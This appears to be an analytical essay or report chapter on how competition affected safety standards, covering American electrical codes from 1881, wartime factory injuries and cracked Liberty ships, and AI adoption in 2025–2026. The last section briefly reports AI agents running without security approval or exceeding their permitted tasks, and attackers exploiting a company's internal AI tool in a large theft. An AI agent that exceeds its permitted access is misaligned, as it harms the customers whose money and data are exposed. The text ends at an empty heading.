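Cost came up repeatedly. Francis Jones of the Postal Telegraph Company warned that very high standards would "stagnate the whole business". Alfred Stone, an architect, said the cost of hiding the wires kept many people from wiring their buildings, since the rules limited them to two or three patented kinds of tube.

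The dispute over how much current a wire may carry shows how this pressure affected the standard. More current makes a wire hotter, and thicker copper costs more. For a copper wire about 12 millimetres thick, two codes set the limit at 175 amperes and the fire insurers' code set it at 218. The lower figure followed a London engineers' rule of 1888, which let a wire warm by only 10°C. Arthur Kennelly, a consulting engineer who had measured the heating, told the conference that a wire was safe if a person could keep a hand on it, which meant a rise of about 20°C on a hot summer day. General Electric's delegate wanted to allow 30°C and said that customers did not want to spend more than necessary on copper.

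The 1897 edition of the National Board of Fire Underwriters' *National Electrical Code* allowed 210 amperes for that wire with rubber insulation. Heat rises with the square of the current, so moving from 175 to 210 amperes produces

$$\left(\frac{210}{175}\right)^2 = 1.44$$

times as much heat, or a rise of roughly 14°C. The national code was therefore looser than the strictest codes it replaced and slightly tighter than the insurers' own. Cost certainly helped to loosen it, but so did Kennelly's measurements, and the new limit stayed well inside the one he thought safe. It would be a stretch to call this erosion.

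William Brophy, who worked for Boston's wire department, said that established contractors followed the rules, but others did the work for less than it cost to do properly and hid it from the inspectors. Here price competition was lowering the standard that people actually applied. Massachusetts already required every city to appoint an inspector of electric wires, and it was amending the law to reach these contractors.

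A committee sent its draft to about 1,200 people in the United States and Europe for comment, and the conference voted unanimously to recommend the result. The insurers' national board adopted it in 1897 in place of its own code. The new code had no legal force by itself, but cities wrote it into their ordinances and insurers enforced it through inspections.

### A laboratory for plugs and switches

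An inspector cannot easily tell by looking at a switch whether it will overheat after a thousand uses. William Merrill, a young electrical engineer, inspected the electrical installations at the Chicago World's Fair of 1893. He then set up a testing laboratory above a fire patrol station, with two employees, $350 of equipment and money from two regional associations of fire insurers, according to UL Research Institutes' *Our History*. He ran his first test on 24 March 1894. The laboratory became Underwriters' Laboratories in 1901, and its UL mark is still on many electrical goods.

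By 1899 the National Board of Fire Underwriters was publishing a list of approved fittings with the code, so electricians knew in advance what an inspector would accept. The insurers had no direct authority over switch manufacturers, but an electrician who fitted an unlisted switch risked having to take it out, so he had a good reason to buy a listed one. Manufacturers could still compete on price, as long as their goods passed the test. Some insurers are now trying to do something similar with AI.

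### Danger as an argument against a competitor

Insurers worried about fire, but electricity could also kill people directly. By the late 1880s, hundreds of telegraph, telephone and lighting wires hung above the streets of Manhattan. An 1884 New York law had ordered companies to bury them, but the companies had largely ignored it. On 11 October 1889, the telegraph lineman John Feeks touched a live wire and died among the overhead wires as a lunchtime crowd watched from below. The city then began to cut down unsafe wires.

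These deaths became part of a commercial fight. Edison's companies sold direct current at about 110 volts, which could serve only customers within a mile or so of a power station. From 1886 George Westinghouse sold alternating current, which transformers could raise to 1,000 volts or more for long-distance transmission and lower again at each building. His system was cheaper to extend, but its wires above the streets were much more dangerous.

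In June 1888 Harold Brown, an electrical engineer, wrote to a New York newspaper demanding a limit of 300 volts on alternating current. He then killed dogs with alternating current in public demonstrations, with help from Edison's laboratory, and obtained Westinghouse generators for the state's first electric chair. Edison also argued for a voltage limit, which would have removed the main advantage of Westinghouse's system and left his own almost unaffected. Westinghouse replied that gas and streetcars killed far more New Yorkers than electricity did.

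Edison was right that high voltage was dangerous, but there were remedies besides the one that suited his business. Companies could have insulated their wires better, separated high-voltage lines from telephone lines or connected circuits to the ground. The campaign did little to bring in rules requiring such measures. In 1892 Edison's company merged with a competitor to form General Electric, which sold alternating current itself, and no large company had much reason to continue the campaign. The Chicago fair was lit by alternating current the following year and had no major electrical fire. This helped reassure the public about alternating current, although it was little evidence about the danger of shocks.

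### Rules against electric shock

The code of 1897 contained some rules that protected people as well as buildings, but nobody had written a full set of rules for protecting people. In 1913 the Bureau of Standards, a federal agency, began to prepare one. Its *Proposed National Electrical Safety Code* (1915) explained that no generally accepted construction rules dealt with the danger to life. The Bureau modeled the proposal on the fire code. It published a revised version for trial in November 1916, 35 years after the New York insurers published their page of fire rules.

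To show why safety rules were needed, the Bureau of Standards' *Scope and Application of the National Electrical Safety Code* (1918) described 100 accidents from 1913, half of them to electrical workers and half to the public. One man died when he picked up a telephone, because a power line had touched the telephone wire. The doctor who came to help also died when he used the same telephone to call for assistance. In another case, a power company refused a fire chief's request to switch off wires near a fire. The wires burned through and fell on a clothesline, and a man died when he touched the clothesline in his back yard.

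In at least six of the fourteen accidents to the public inside buildings, wires had crossed or probably crossed, sometimes bringing high voltage into a room where people expected almost none. The victims had no way to see the danger, and the fault often lay with a company they had never dealt with. Low voltage could also be fatal. A man with damp hands died in his garage after touching a worn lamp cord that carried no more than 110 volts.

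The list is good evidence of how people died and which rules might have saved them, but it cannot show how common such accidents were. The Bureau took most of it from newspapers, chose equal numbers of workers and members of the public, and warned readers not to infer a ratio or an annual total.

These rules came so much later partly because nobody had the incentive to write them that fire insurers, who paid when a building burned, had to write fire rules. When a lineman died, his family usually had to sue his employer and prove negligence, and the courts often accepted the defence that he had known the risks of the job, so the harm was largely external to the employer.

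That changed after 1911, when states began to pass workmen's compensation laws, which made employers pay for injuries at work whoever was at fault. Employers bought insurance against the cost, which gave their insurers the same motive that fire insurers had in 1881. The insurers' compensation bureau criticised early drafts of the safety code and later used the code to set its rates for power stations and lines. A company that ignored a rule paid more, with higher charges for more dangerous omissions.

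The timing fits this explanation well but doesn't prove it, because the same years brought new state commissions to regulate power companies and a general enthusiasm for engineering standards. Compensation laws also did nothing for a child who touched a fallen wire, so the pressure to prevent such accidents had to come from public officials. In Boston, an early case, the wire department was legally responsible for preventing deaths, so at the 1896 conference Brophy opposed bare high-voltage conductors in power stations. The manager of a lighting company thought owners should be free to risk their own machinery where the voltage was low.

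States adopted the safety code unevenly. In July 1917, Pennsylvania's labour department made the code compulsory, except for the section on power lines, while West Virginia, Nevada and Georgia only recommended it. The Bureau had asked for a lenient first year because it thought some states would delay adopting the code if they had to enforce it strictly at once.

### Britain went more slowly

Britain had electric light as early as the United States did, and its government regulated the business much sooner. The Electric Lighting Act of 1882 let a local authority buy out an electricity company after 21 years, for the value of its equipment and land alone. Investors disliked the prospect of losing a successful business at that price. Parliament extended the period to 42 years in 1888, and more companies then started. In the early 1930s about a third of British homes had electricity, roughly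 half the American share. The Act probably wasn't the only cause of this gap, since British towns had cheap gas and many owned the gasworks.

Jones gave a different explanation in 1896, telling the conference that over-cautious safety rules from London's Board of Trade, a government department, had held back the business. Kennelly's evidence at the same meeting suggests otherwise. The Board had just issued a rule that let wires warm by about 17°C, while the American codes of the day allowed about 10°C and 14°C. Jones may have been thinking of the London engineers' stricter limit of 1888, which two of the American codes had copied.

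On this one point, Britain had the looser official rule even though it adopted electricity more slowly. This one limit doesn't show which country was safer overall. Slower adoption exposed fewer British people to shocks and fires, and late buyers could choose equipment whose faults earlier customers had discovered. But the Act slowed adoption by frightening investors, which gave companies no reason to wire each house more carefully.

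A proper comparison would need deaths per customer in both countries, but American records were too poor for that. Even for workplace accidents, which the states did try to count, the safety engineer DeBlois wrote in *Has the Industrial Accident Rate Declined Since 1913?* that the country had no adequate system for collecting statistics.

### Did faster factories have more accidents?

By the 1920s electrified factories were producing far more per hour, and safety engineers worried that the pace was injuring workers. Insurers put the question to the American Engineering Council, a national body of engineers, which published *Safety and production* in 1928. Its committee collected records from companies in dozens of industries. For each industrial group, it compared the trend in output per hour worked with the trends in accident frequency (injuries per hour worked) and severity (time lost per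 hour worked).

Output per hour rose in 80% of the groups, accident frequency fell in 52%, and accident severity fell in 68%. Nineteen groups with 513,083 employees, including electric light and power, had higher output and lower accident frequency and severity. Ten groups with 72,200 employees, including car makers, had higher output but also higher accident frequency and severity.

The committee then sorted the workers into four classes. *Safety and Production* gives the ratio for "safe" factories as 109 to one, which implies about 845,000 workers in the largest class.

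| | Output per hour rose | Output per hour fell |
|---|---|---|
| "Safe": accident rates fell | about 845,000 | 7,754 |
| "Unsafe": accident rates rose | 72,200 | 7,377 |

From these totals the committee calculated a correlation of 0.835 and concluded that a safe factory was eleven times likelier to be productive than an unsafe one. Both numbers come from the same ratio. Among "safe" factories, 109 workers were in productive groups for each worker in an unproductive one, and among "unsafe" factories the figure was 9.8. Dividing one by the other gives $r = 11.1$, and the committee's coefficient matches

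$$\frac{r-1}{r+1} = \frac{10.1}{12.1} = 0.835$$

This makes the link between safety and output sound stronger than it is. In safe factories, 99% of workers were in groups with rising output, against 91% in unsafe ones. Output fell in very few groups, so the comparison depends on about 15,000 workers out of more than 900,000. The usual correlation coefficient, calculated from the same four totals, is only about 0.18.

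The result also depends on how the committee sorted the groups. It counted roughly 330,000 workers as "safe" even though their accident frequency had gone up, because severity had fallen and output had grown faster than accidents. It left out another 86,000 whose records were mixed. Sorting all the groups by severity alone raises the committee's coefficient to about 0.88, while sorting them by frequency alone lowers it to about −0.2, meaning accidents tended to become more frequent where output was rising. Part of that reversal might come from better reporting of minor injuries. Either way, the data don't support a firm claim that safety and output rose together.

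The committee ran another test on 330 individual plants. In 81 "high level" plants, output rose and accident frequency fell together in 60.9% of the year-to-year changes, compared with 47.3% across all the plants. But the committee had selected those 81 plants because they showed this pattern in at least 60% of their changes, so the test was circular.

Where safety and production did improve together, good management is a likely reason for both. The companies in the nineteen best groups were mostly famous and, according to *Safety and Production*, had a reputation for progressive management. A capable manager might buy better machines and also guard them properly, without either improvement causing the other. There is some evidence of a direct link, since in one set of records each accident lost about six hours of uninjured workers' time, but that is a small saving compared with the cost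 of guards and inspectors.

*Safety and Production* offers evidence against the idea that higher output always reduces safety. Chemical companies raised output per hour by 24% between 1921 and 1923 while cutting accident frequency by 43%. But the study also reported that work had recently become more dangerous per hour across industry, even though making each car or pair of shoes caused fewer injuries. It treats hazard per hour as the more important measure and calls its rise "even alarming".

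### What rose, and what stayed in the walls

American electrical safety standards grew from almost nothing while the technology spread. The 1881 page had five numbered rules, the 1897 code had 72, and the Bureau's 1915 draft added 293 for the protection of life. The code also grew to cover new uses, and the 1920 edition added eleven requirements for lifts alone, according to NEMA's *The 1920 National Electrical Code* (2019). These counts don't measure compliance, but the Bureau reported in 1918 that cities generally enforced the fire code. The total number of accidents may still have risen, because the share of homes with electricity grew more than twentyfold between 1899 and 1930.

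Electrification began without a high safety standard, so the danger was that competition from cheap contractors would keep the standard from rising rather than lower it. Insurers and city inspectors could resist this pressure because they dealt directly with adopters, building by building. A power company also gained nothing by moving to a town without an inspector, because its customers would not move with it.

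Most of the harm also showed quickly. People could usually trace a fire or a death to a particular wire and learn from it within weeks. Bad insulation was the exception, since it could decay unseen for years. When delegates in 1896 praised old installations that had never given trouble, Merrill replied that he knew of two high-voltage wires that had shared a metal staple on a door-case for eight years without an accident, and that this didn't make it good construction.

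Switching off the current took a moment, but replacing the wiring meant opening walls and stopping work. Merrill told the conference that about 80% of power plants had bare main conductors and that it would be hard to make them change. The Bureau's 1915 draft allowed for this difficulty by applying in full only to new installations. Owners of old ones had to make expensive changes only where there was serious danger, and cheap repairs, such as connecting a machine's frame to the ground, could be made within a reasonable time. Each year without a rule therefore added buildings to which the eventual rule would only partly apply.

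## American war production, 1940–1945: output quotas and workplace injuries

In January 1942, a month after the attack on Pearl Harbor, President Franklin Roosevelt set American industry's quotas for the year: 60,000 aircraft, 45,000 tanks and 6 million tons of merchant ships, more than five times the 1941 tonnage. Factories and shipyards, unlike the weapons laboratories of the time, mostly made things that somebody already knew how to make. Car makers had mastered mass production, and shipbuilders knew how to weld. Those methods had to spread to thousands of plants and millions of new workers, so war production was a diffusion race, and a much faster one than electrification.

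The rivals and rewards differed from those of a commercial race, though. A war contractor had one buyer, the government, which often repaid its costs and added a fee, so it had little reason to save money on goggles or machine guards. But it did have a reason to save time. The Maritime Commission, which ordered merchant ships for the government, paid shipyards a larger fee for building quickly and with fewer hours of labour.

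The United States could not reach an agreement with Germany to slow war production, and most Americans saw defeat as close to the worst possible outcome. But the government could impose the same safety rule on all its contractors at once.

### More injuries, and more per hour

The federal Bureau of Labor Statistics called an injury disabling if it killed or permanently impaired a worker, or kept the worker off the job past the day of the accident. The Bureau measured the frequency of these injuries as the number per million hours worked, as Kossoris explained in *Accident-Record Manual for Industrial Plants* (1944). The totals in the table come mainly from Kossoris's *Work Injuries in the United States During 1944* (1945), and the manufacturing rates for 1940 to 1944 from McElroy and McCormack's *Injuries and Accident Causes in the Slaughtering and Meat-Packing Industry 1943* (1946). The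 rates for 1938 and 1939 are approximate, calculated by scaling the 1940 rate with a Bureau index that follows the same plants from year to year.

| Year | Disabling injuries, all work | Deaths | Manufacturing injuries per million hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1938 | 1,375,600 | – | about 14.6 |
| 1939 | – | – | about 14.9 |
| 1940 | under 2 million | – | 15.3 |
| 1941 | 2,180,200 | – | 18.1 |
| 1942 | 2,267,700 | 18,100 | 19.9 |
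| 1943 | 2,414,000 | 18,400 | 20.0 |
| 1944 | 2,230,400 | 15,900 | 18.4 |

Total injuries rose by about a million between 1938 and 1943, and more than three quarters of the increase had come by the end of 1941, when the United States had just entered the war. Measuring from 1938 exaggerates the rise, because that was a recession year and many factories were half idle.

Factory injuries rose by 26% in 1943, according to Kossoris's *Work Injuries in the United States During 1943* (1944), almost entirely because a larger workforce put in about a quarter more hours. The injury rate barely changed that year, but it had risen by 31% since 1940, or by 25% in the index that follows the same plants. At the 1940 rate, factories would have had 160,000 to 190,000 fewer injuries in 1943 than the 802,500 the Bureau of Labor Statistics estimated.

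The improvement in 1944 was smaller than the national totals suggest. Construction injuries fell from 260,100 to 99,600 because the country had almost stopped building. The decline in construction accounts for 87% of the drop in total injuries and more than half of the drop in deaths. The death totals are also uncertain because they include 4,800 farm deaths in each year. The Bureau had only fragmentary data on farms and used the same estimate for both years.

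The same-plant index also separates injuries by how serious they were. It sets 1926 at 100.

| Manufacturing injuries per hour | 1940 | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All disabling injuries | 75.3 | 85.8 | 93.5 | 94.4 | 88.3 |
| Death or permanent total disability | 71.4 | 80.3 | 70.7 | 70.7 | 62.8 |
| Permanent partial disability, such as a lost finger | 84.8 | 93.7 | 83.4 | 83.4 | 75.4 |
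| Temporary disability | 75.6 | 86.3 | 94.1 | 95.0 | 89.7 |

Injuries of all kinds became more frequent in 1941. After that, only temporary injuries stayed above their 1940 level, and by 1944 an hour of factory work was less likely to kill or maim than before the war. New workers may have had more minor accidents, or plants may have recorded minor injuries more carefully as officials pressed them to keep records. In either case, the rise in the overall rate overstates how much more dangerous factories became.

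Some of the rise would probably have happened in any boom. The same index rose from 78.0 in 1931 to 93.6 in 1934, as factories rehired during the Depression without war quotas, and fell from 85.8 to 71.7 in the recession of 1938. The manufacturing rate was still 18.8 in 1947, two years after the war, according to *Work Injuries in the United States During 1948* (Barker, 1950). Barker observed that injuries often grow faster than employment when an expanding industry runs short of skilled workers. The rate returned to its pre-war level only around 1950, when it was 14.7 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 1952).

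### Beginners, crowding and worn machines

McElroy and McCormack blamed the wartime increase on several conditions. Trained workers left for the armed forces or the new war industries, and people with no industrial experience replaced them. Managers pressed for more output. Plants crowded extra workers into the same space and ran their machines hard, without enough spare parts to repair them.

These problems combined in the shipyards. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Shipyard Injuries and Their Causes 1941* (1943) found 27 disabling injuries per million hours worked in 93 yards. In yards that reported in both 1940 and 1941, the rate rose by 20%. New workers learned the job from experienced ones, many of whom were leaving for better jobs. One safety engineer said the industry's greatest hazard was "the lack of trained supervisors". Most yards offered some protective equipment, such as goggles,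 but few made workers wear it, and safety training seldom went beyond a short lecture on the first day. The rate was 48.9 in the smallest yards and 17.4 in the largest, probably in part because most of the larger yards had full-time safety departments.

Many war plants worked two or three shifts a day, which left little time for maintenance. The National Park Service's *Hazards on the Home Front* adds that some companies became lax about enforcing safety codes. Long hours must have tired workers in the busiest plants, but the average factory week in June 1943 was only 45.1 hours, about two hours longer than a year earlier.

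Weapons plants had some of the lowest injury rates in manufacturing, which suggests that pressure for output was not the main cause of injuries. In 1943 the rate was 9.7 in aircraft factories, 12.2 in tank factories and 15.5 in gun factories, compared with a manufacturing average of 20.0 and 58.4 in sawmills. The comparison is imperfect because the work differs and many weapons plants were large and new. But the rate in breweries, which had no war quota, rose from 35.3 to 46.2 in 1944. Kossoris attributed this mostly to deteriorating equipment and packaging. The war effort took skilled workers and spare parts from other industries, which made work more dangerous for some people who weren't making weapons.

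At Port Chicago, a naval pier near San Francisco, officers pushed sailors to load ammunition onto ships faster by making crews compete and posting their tonnages, although the men had little training in handling explosives. On 17 July 1944 the cargo blew up and killed 320 people, most of them Black sailors. The explosion destroyed the evidence, so nobody knows whether haste caused it. The factory figures do not include these deaths because they cover civilian industry.

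Explosives factories handled similar materials, and their injury rate was 5.3 per million hours in both 1943 and 1944. But 4.6% of the injuries in explosives plants in 1943 caused death or permanent total disability, against 0.4% in manufacturing as a whole. Multiplying each share by its injury rate gives about 0.24 such injuries per million hours in explosives plants and 0.08 in all manufacturing, so an hour's work in an explosives plant was about three times as likely to kill or completely disable someone. Kossoris was therefore too generous in taking the low injury rate as proof that proper precautions could make the most hazardous work safe.

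### Which labour laws gave way

The government loosened limits on working hours more than it loosened safety rules. According to the *Thirty-First Annual Report of the Secretary of Labor* (1944), which covers the year to June 1943, 29 states and the District of Columbia reported acting on employers' requests to relax labour laws for war production. Officials issued permits for women to work more than eight hours a day or on late-night shifts, and for minors to work more than eight hours a day or take jobs that the law ordinarily closed to them.

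Federal law still required extra pay for overtime beyond 40 hours a week. Inspectors also kept enforcing the safety provisions of the Walsh-Healey Act, a 1936 law that bars federal contractors from using hazardous workplaces. By mid-1943 the Department had agreements with 20 states under which state inspectors checked contractors for both state and federal rules in one visit. It helped ten states draft new safety codes that year but turned down four more because it didn't have enough staff. Written safety rules were still growing, but inspectors were scarce, and the rules they had no time to check did little to improve safety in practice.

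Eight federal agencies, including the army, the navy and the Maritime Commission, also resisted the loosened limits. In a joint statement, they recommended a day off for each worker about every seven days and a 48-hour week in most industries. They wanted plants to run around the clock, but they warned that tired workers made more mistakes, missed work more often and eventually produced little or nothing in the extra hours.

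### Arguing for safety as a way to get more output

The same reasoning guided the National Committee for the Conservation of Manpower in War Industries, which the Department of Labor had set up in 1940. More than 600 safety engineers from private industry gave it about a fifth of their time for a dollar a year. They advised 8,400 plants in the year to June 1943. A related programme at engineering colleges taught safety to some 39,000 supervisors. EHS Today's *Seven Decades of Safety* quotes Channing Dooley, who ran a federal training programme, as saying in 1942 that safety was "fundamental in getting out maximum war production".

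The 1928 engineers' study of factory safety had made a similar claim with weak statistics, but the wartime version rested on a simple count of lost time. Kossoris estimated that injuries caused the loss of nearly 57 million working days in 1943. The total was 274 million days when it included the future work of people who had died or been permanently injured. Competent safety engineers thought at least half of all accidents were cheap and practical to prevent.

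Across a workforce of 54 million, though, the 57 million days lost to injuries came to about one day per worker per year, or roughly a third of 1% of working time. That was about twice the loss from strikes in the first half of 1943, and politicians cared a great deal about strikes. But adding two hours to the working week added about 5% to working time, so a manager who cared only about output would accept more injuries in return for longer hours, at least until fatigue set in. Accidents also damaged machines and took up supervisors' time, so the full loss was higher, perhaps several times higher. Lost output was a good enough argument for buying a machine guard, but it would rarely have persuaded anyone to miss a quota.

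Employers also had weak financial reasons to prevent injuries. In the 1910s, workmen's compensation had pushed employers and their insurers to make electrical work safer, but a wartime contractor whose costs the government repaid could pass the premiums on to the government. Injured workers bore much of the loss. The National Park Service notes that compensation rarely kept a family out of poverty and that some companies refused to pay claims. Safety posters used characters such as "Otto Nobetter" to blame accidents on careless workers, which drew attention away from crowded aisles and unguarded machines.

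The Committee's results are hard to judge because there was no comparison group of unadvised plants. The Department of Labor reported that accident rates fell in 74% of the roughly 4,400 advised plants that kept records. The report's opening pages instead give a 75% decrease in accidents, which looks like a garbled version of that figure. Accidents at a single plant vary a lot from year to year, and plants were probably more likely to seek advice after a bad spell, so many would have improved anyway.

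Such figures can be misleading, as meat packing shows. McElroy and McCormack credited a national safety campaign with helping to cut the industry's injury rate from 47.6 in 1943 to 35.9 in 1944. But Kossoris found practically no change in 202 plants that reported in both years. The campaign had led far more plants to report in 1944, and the new ones apparently had fewer accidents.

### The recovery in the shipyards

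The shipbuilding record is more convincing. The rate fell from 33.1 in 1942 to 31.5 in 1943 and 23.6 in 1944, and Kossoris attributed the last drop largely to the Maritime Commission's accident-prevention work. Early in 1943 the Commission and the navy had issued minimum safety and health requirements for every yard under contract, and consultants visited yards to check compliance. The Commission and the navy could do this because they were the yards' main customers, and a yard that disliked their demands could not turn to a more lenient customer the way a mill owner could turn to another fire insurer.

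In 172 yards that reported in both 1943 and 1944, the injury rate fell by 25%, as much as in the whole industry, so a change in which yards reported doesn't explain the drop. Employment in those yards had also stopped growing, which probably helped because there were fewer beginners. Car plants, by then largely making military vehicles, cut their rate by 19% in the same year without the Commission. The Commission probably sped up an improvement that also had other causes.

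Serious shipyard accidents did not decline in the same way, and time lost per hour worked rose by 18% in those 172 yards. The Bureau counted each death as 6,000 lost days and each lost limb as a fixed number, so a few more serious accidents could outweigh the prevention of hundreds of sprains. Yards may have found it easier to prevent common minor injuries, such as by clearing walkways, than to prevent falls from a hull.

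### Ships that cracked

A rushed method can produce faulty products as well as injure workers. Before the war, American shipyards joined most hull plates with rivets. Welding saved steel and labour, was quick to learn, and let yards build large sections on the ground and lift them into place. Liberty cargo ships took more than 200 days to build at first and about 40 by 1943. Yards competed to build them fastest, and in November 1942 one in Richmond, California, launched the *Robert E. Peary* less than five days after starting to assemble its hull.

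On 16 January 1943 the deck and sides of the new tanker *Schenectady* split while it lay in calm water at its dock in Portland, Oregon, and the ship broke almost in two. The Secretary of the Navy appointed a board of investigation that April, and it published its final report in July 1946. The board considered 4,694 welded merchant ships, more than half of them Liberty ships, and found that 970 had suffered fractures. In 24 ships the crack ran right across the main load-bearing deck. Fractures caused the loss of eight ships and 26 lives.

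The board traced the fractures to both the steel and the ships' design. The steel turned brittle in cold weather if it had a notch, and the ships had many notches, such as flawed welds and the square corners of cargo hatches, where stress concentrated. A crack in a riveted hull usually stopped at the edge of a plate, but a welded hull was in effect one piece of steel, so a crack could keep going until the ship broke. The usual tests measured how hard a steel plate could be pulled before it gave way, which did little to predict how it would behave with a notch in a cold sea.

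Engineers had some warning, since a welded bridge at Hasselt in Belgium had collapsed in cold weather in 1938. Pressure for output may also have lowered quality. In March 1943 a Senate committee under Harry Truman heard that a steel mill had faked tests on plate for the war programme. Decades later, the economist Peter Thompson went back to the wartime records and concluded that part of the yards' apparent productivity gain had come from lower quality, which he judged by later fractures. This is the clearest case of erosion in the war record, although the board's findings suggest that carefully built ships with the same steel and hatches would still have cracked.

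The Liberty ships shared a design and therefore its flaws, which is the correlated risk in Choi and colleagues' model. The shared design also made repairs simpler. Yards rounded and reinforced the hatch corners, and they cut slots along the hull and covered them with riveted straps to stop cracks from spreading. Serious fractures became much rarer in the altered ships. The societies that set construction rules for ships did not require tougher steel until after the war.

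The United States was probably right to weld the ships before anyone fully understood the risk. German submarines sank more than 1,000 Allied and neutral ships in 1942 alone, so waiting several years for better steel would almost certainly have led to more deaths than the fractures did. Speed was a much weaker reason for leaving the hatch corners square, because yards could have rounded them without much delay if somebody had tested the design in the cold.

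### What could be put right afterwards

The government could restore many of the rules it had relaxed. The Department of Labor's postwar plans included revoking the permits for minors and women as soon as the war ended. A shipyard could alter a cracked ship in weeks. The cause of an injury such as a severed finger was usually obvious, and an employer could train a beginner or put a guard on a press the day after an accident.

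Shipyard workers insulated pipes and boilers with large amounts of asbestos, and its dust causes lung disease and cancer that may appear 20 to 50 years later. The 1943 shipyard requirements included precautions against the dust, but yards often ignored them. In 1946 a team that included Philip Drinker, the Maritime Commission's chief health consultant, published a study of 1,074 pipe coverers in yards building naval vessels. The team found only three cases of asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, and concluded that the trade was not dangerous. All three men had done the work for more than 20 years, but about 95% of those examined had done it for less than ten. Most of the workers who would fall ill had not yet had time to do so, and their past exposure could not be undone.

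## What adopting firms do: cut checks or demand proof of safety

The American government could impose safety rules on shipyards in 1943 because it was almost their only customer. Most companies that adopted AI in 2025 and 2026 chose their own checks, and there are two opposing views of how competition affects that choice. One is that companies in a hurry drop whatever slows them down, such as having a person read the AI's work or having the security team approve a new tool. The other is that customers avoid products they distrust, so careful companies win business and competition raises standards.

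### A software company told to double its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers a goal of doubling the number of pull requests they completed by using AI. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague normally reviews before it takes effect. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Because the number of developers also grew, the company's total more than tripled, while the number of reviewers grew by only half.

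| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Total pull requests (before = 100) | 100 | 310 |
| Share that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share that a person commented on | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share that an AI tool reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |

For every 100 pull requests before, there were 310 afterward. The number a person commented on rose from 39 to about 65, and the number nobody looked at rose from 11 to about 99. The staff were therefore doing more careful reviewing than before, but nine times as many changes had no human reader. The median change also grew from 35 lines to 61.

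The share of pull requests that reverted (undid) an earlier change fell slightly, so the most obvious sign of trouble did not appear. He and colleagues conclude only that quality did not drop suddenly. Reverts don't capture bugs that nobody has noticed, service failures that engineers fix in other ways, or working code that will be hard to maintain. A large increase in new changes also lowers the share of reverts by raising the total.

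Data that include service failures look worse. Hyrax's *The Review Gap Is Now Measurable* (2026) summarises two years of records on 22,000 developers from Faros AI, a company that sells software for measuring engineering teams. Incidents per pull request rose by 243%, and merges with no review rose by 31%. *Agentic Code Review*, by the engineer Osmani, also finds that output rose sharply and quality fell across several 2026 datasets. Although larger code changes could explain some of the extra incidents even if reviewers were as careful as ever, and Faros has a commercial interest in the results, a rise that large is hard to dismiss.

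Whether the software company's safety standard fell depends on how good the AI reviewers are, which researchers have only begun to measure. Human review certainly shrank, because the company chose to start approving some changes automatically late in the period. It did so to meet an internal target, and the study has no evidence about whether competitors prompted it.

In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large multinational software company and interviewed 24 others. About 300 of those surveyed answered each question about how review had changed since AI-assisted coding began. Of these, 42% more often felt pressure to review faster, and 13% felt it less often. Reviews less thorough than the developer wanted had become more common for 47% and less common for 19%. Almost half said developers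 were now more often unable to explain their own code changes.

One interviewee said colleagues "want an approval, they don't want a review". Others blamed targets, such as merging three pull requests a week, and managers who assumed AI had made all work faster. Using AI to review code was not linked to an easier workload, although most people who did it thought it made their reviews better and faster. Only about 9% of the developers invited took part, and people with complaints may have been more likely to answer.

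### Agents that nobody approved

A mistake by an AI agent can do more damage than a mistake in a draft, because the agent may be able to read customer records, send messages or change a live system. Companies usually have a security team that approves software with that kind of access.

The most quoted figure is that 85.6% of agents went into use without full security approval. Shadow AI Watch takes it from a survey by Gravitee, which sells tools for managing agents, and cautions that the respondents were not a random sample. Gravitee's own summary instead reports that 14.4% of organisations said all their agents had full approval. If that wording is right, the 85.6% is a share of organisations rather than agents, and would include a company that had approved 49 of its 50 agents.

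The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, found that 82% of enterprises had AI agents they hadn't known about. If an agent went beyond its permitted task, 38% required a person to approve the action and 11% blocked it automatically. According to The Paypers, the survey covered 418 IT and security staff in January 2026, and nearly two thirds reported an agent-related security incident in the past year. In another survey published by the Cloud Security Alliance, that share was 47%, so such figures are rough.

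Other surveys have found broadly similar results. Netskope (2026) found that 73% of organisations had AI tools and 7% enforced security policy for them in real time. In Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026), fewer than half of more than 300 security executives could confidently say where their agents were and what those agents could access.

Netskope, Okta and Token Security, which paid for the January survey, all sell security products, so they gain from alarming results. None of these surveys compares the same companies before and after they came under pressure to adopt, so they are good evidence that standards for agents are low but not that they have fallen. Many of the surveyed companies had no rules for agents to begin with.

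### The Binance theft

Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, did loosen a rule it already had. On 29 October 2026 thieves took about $6.3 billion from it. According to *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened* (Landymore, 2026), the attack began in June, when an engineer searched for a popular AI coding tool, clicked on a malicious advertisement and installed a tampered program. Binance noticed and replaced the computer, but the hackers had learned who worked on its wallets, the systems that hold customers' money.

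In September a hacker posing as a project director offered another engineer a job interview, which led to a test assignment containing hidden malicious code. In October the hackers used that engineer's computer to exploit one of Binance's internal AI tools. EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026) reports that the internal tools helped them reach the wallet engineers' devices. Fake job offers and tampered downloads are old tricks. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, security executive Ori Segal argued that the only new element was that the victim's own AI had become part of the attack.

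EconoTimes' *Binance Tightens Employee Access After This Year’s AI Push* (2026) reports that co-chief executive Yi He said on 28 November that Binance had loosened some employees' permissions during that year's AI push. Executives rarely say this so plainly. InternetUA's *Binance пов’язала злам на $6,3 млрд із надмірними дозволами для ШІ* (2026), in Ukrainian, adds that she thought these permissions might be linked to the theft, but that Binance had not yet established the final technical cause. She did not say that Binance was trying to keep up with a competitor, so her statement is strong evidence that a rush to adopt AI lowered a standard, but weaker evidence that rivalry did.

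Binance reversed course within weeks and had rebuilt the AI tool by 3 November, according to Slashdot's *Binance Says Hackers Used Fake Job Interviews* (2026). It then limited staff to the information their jobs required and invited three outside companies to audit it. Binance had borne most of the loss itself, replacing 98% of the missing assets within two days, so it had a strong reason to fix the fault. It also had the money to survive, as Roberts (2026) predicted in *Binance will survive the $6.3 billion hack*. A smaller exchange would probably have passed the loss on to its customers.

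### The first jet airliner

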